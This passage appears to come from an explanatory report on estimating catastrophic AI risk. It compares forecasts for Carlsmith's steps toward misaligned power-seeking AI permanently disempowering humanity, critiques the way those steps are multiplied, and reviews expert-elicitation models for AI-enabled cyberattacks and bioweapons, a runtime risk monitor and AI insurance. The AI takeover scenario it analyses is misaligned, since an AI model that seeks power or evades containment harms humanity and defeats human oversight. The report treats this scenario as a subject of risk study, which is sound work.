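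Open Philanthropy published reviews by 12 people, most of whom gave their own numbers for the steps. The table includes two of them: Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, and the philosopher David Thorstad. The last column gives the median answers of a group of superforecasters in May 2023.

| Step | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and understands the world well enough to gain power | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
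| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

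The 12 reviewers' overall estimates ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, with a median of about 3 percent. Splitting the argument into steps did not make the reviewers agree, but it shows where they disagree. Kokotajlo and Thorstad gave almost the same answers for the first and last steps. Their answers differed by a factor of 750 on whether alignment is hard and by a factor of 190 on whether AI could take over, which together make their overall estimates differ by a factor of more than 140,000. Research on when powerful AI will arrive would therefore do little to settle their dispute.

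Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. After the superforecasters gave a much lower figure, he became somewhat more skeptical of his own view, but he did not find most of their written arguments persuasive. He also pointed out that the last step is largely a question of ethics, which forecasting skill does not qualify someone to answer.

Such an estimate also depends on what counts as the risk. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* noted that a narrow definition of misalignment lowers the estimate by moving some dangers into another category. A reader might take the low estimate as reassurance about AI in general, even though it leaves out catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI.

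### Does multiplying the steps make the result too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. Many people hesitate to give a step a probability close to 100 percent. If each of six steps really has a 95 percent chance, the chance of all six is 74 percent. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 80 percent will get 26 percent.

When people estimate the chance of each step in a sequence, they may also fail to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of six steps has a 90 percent chance if it is hard and a 10 percent chance if it is easy. Each step then has a 50 percent chance on its own, and multiplying the six gives 1.6 percent. But if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, so the chance of the second rises to 82 percent. The correct chance of all six happening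 is about 27 percent, 17 times as high. Silver made a similar mistake when estimating Trump's chance of winning the nomination.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the reviewer with the highest estimate, calls 5 percent "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, so analysts should split survival into steps instead of disaster. This can reverse the result. With six required steps that each have an 80 percent chance, the chance of disaster is 26 percent if the steps are required for disaster and 74 percent if they are required for survival.

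Two comparisons suggest that breaking a risk into steps lowers people's estimates, though by very different amounts. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the steps gives about 0.2 percent, a fifth of their overall estimate. In a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, the average direct estimate was 23.2 percent, while multiplying the average answers for six steps gave 18.7 percent. Neither comparison shows which figure is more accurate, since people's direct estimates may be too high.

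Avoiding extreme numbers can also raise a result. If Thorstad is right that the alignment step has a 0.1 percent chance, someone who says 5 percent to avoid sounding overconfident will make the final risk 50 times too high. In the discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith replies to the objection that not splitting a claim into steps can hide how many things must all be true. He added a version with fewer steps, which is a sensible check. An analyst could go further and ask the same people to estimate the risk directly, from the steps to disaster, and from the requirements for survival, then explain any differences.

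### Distributions instead of single numbers

The survey of 42 people comes from *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry by Bates, who has a background in health economics. Bates argued that single numbers hide how uncertain people are about each step. In each of 5,000 simulations, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers. About half of the results were below 3 percent, and about one in 20 was 50 percent or higher.

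One very low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers can't compensate because no probability can exceed 100 percent. Bates summarized the simulations as a 1.6 percent risk of catastrophe if someone builds human-level AI, compared with 18.7 percent from multiplying the average answers. The essay concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent.

Most of the drop comes from how Bates averaged the simulations. The 1.6 percent is a geometric mean of odds, which gives very low results a lot of influence. The simple average, which is the right input for a cost-benefit analysis, is 9.6 percent. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, using the simple average raises the expected loss from $160 billion to $960 billion.

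Picking each answer from a random person also ignores how one person's answers are related. Someone who expects alignment to be hard may also expect AI to be hard to contain, but the simulation combines that person's answer on alignment with someone else's on containment. When a critic raised this, Bates calculated the results with each person's answers kept together.

| How the answers are combined | Geometric mean of odds | Simple average |
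|---|---|---|
| Each step from a random person | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The same survey can therefore support a risk of 1.6 percent or 17.3 percent. The claim that the world probably has a low risk is weaker still, because the simulations only count combinations of people's opinions. As with Krishnan's thousand worlds, that count is not a probability.

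Bates's practical advice is better founded. The results are so spread out that it would be valuable to find out whether the risk is high or low before spending heavily on either assumption. In the simulations, whether a result was high-risk or low-risk depended heavily on the answers about whether AI could gain enough power to overcome humanity. The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least partly expert put that chance at 76 percent on average, compared with 57 percent for the whole group. Bates suggests studying this question more, which researchers can do partly by testing whether people can contain existing systems.

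### Models built from tests and expert judgment

Some researchers now combine expert judgment with tests of AI systems. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Malcolm Murray and colleagues showed experts a set of hacking tasks and asked how likely a cyberattack would be to succeed if the attackers had an AI model that could solve them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Steve Barrett and colleagues then built nine models of different attacks. Each estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do.

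Suppose 50 groups each attempt four attacks a year, a tenth of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 60, the attempts per group to five and the success rate to 15 percent, the expected loss rises to $225 million. Security companies and insurers can compare these figures with real attacks and find errors in the model within a few years. Barrett and colleagues also used AI models as simulated experts. This makes the work cheaper, but if the AI models learned from similar data, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

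The Forecasting Research Institute took a similar approach to biology in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters for the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA would lower that to about 0.4 percent, which is a risk reduction of about 73 percent in the cost-benefit formula.

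Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, but testing showed that an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. They were badly wrong about the part of the forecast that researchers could check. Their error doesn't show whether 1.5 percent is too high or too low, because the test measures knowledge and an attacker also needs materials, skill and intent. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND experiment in which teams playing terrorists planned biological attacks, and access to an AI model made little difference to their plans. Experiments like this are better evidence than a test score, but researchers have to repeat them as AI improves.

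Another way to validate expert judgment is to include questions whose answers the organizers already know, then give more weight to the experts who do well on them. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke examined 33 such studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). They used some of these questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Weighting experts by performance worked better than weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies, on a combined measure of accuracy and precision. Cooke invented the method, so he had an interest in the result. For AI catastrophe, organizers could test experts only on related matters such as cyberattacks or test scores, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about track records would still apply.

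In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose estimating the risk from an AI system while people are using it. Their program predicts how the system will behave and treats unexpected behavior as evidence of a problem in its data, hardware or algorithms. It can then restrict the part that seems responsible. They define risk as expected harm, so someone still has to specify how harmful each outcome would be. The program could detect that a system was becoming less predictable, but it could not determine from behavior alone whether a failure would cost $1 million or $10 trillion.

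### What can insurers add?

Insurers have some advantages over other forecasters. They lose money if they underestimate a risk they cover, and they can demand information from a company before insuring it. An AI developer, for example, might show an insurer internal safety records that it would never publish. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that takes too few precautions.

But an insurance premium is a poor measure of the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose an insurer charges an AI company $6 million a year for a policy that pays up to $1 billion. Dividing the premium by the maximum payout suggests an annual risk of 0.6 percent, but the premium also has to cover the insurer's expenses and the cost of holding reserves, so the insurer might believe the risk is only 0.2 percent. The insurer would also pay the same $1 billion whether the company did $1 billion of damage or $10 trillion,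 so it has little reason to study how the smaller loss could grow into the larger one.

Insurers learn from experience to correct their mistakes about car crashes within a year or two. Those who cover cyberattacks also adjust their models as claims arrive, although Carpenter and colleagues cite a review that found little research on how large the losses can get. Catastrophes are too rare for insurers to learn this way. An insurer that charged nothing to cover a catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year would have a 98 percent chance of going 20 years without a claim, and would meanwhile win customers from more careful competitors.

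In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers when insurance makes companies safer. Insurance can make them more careless because the insurer will pay for the damage. But a company whose assets are much smaller than the harm it could do already has too little reason to be careful, and an insurer that inspects it and sets conditions may make it more careful. In other industries, some insurers have funded safety research and enforced strict standards, while others have underpriced risks to win business or accepted precautions that existed only on paper.

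Trout recommends that governments require the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the growth of AI insurance but did not fund the research. A single insurer would not need to cut prices to win customers, and it could compare safety records across the industry. But it would produce only one estimate of the risk, and if it were a mutual, the AI companies that owned it would have a reason to prefer low premiums. Before using the insurer's figures in a cost-benefit analysis, a government would need independent underwriters to estimate the same scenarios without seeing those figures.
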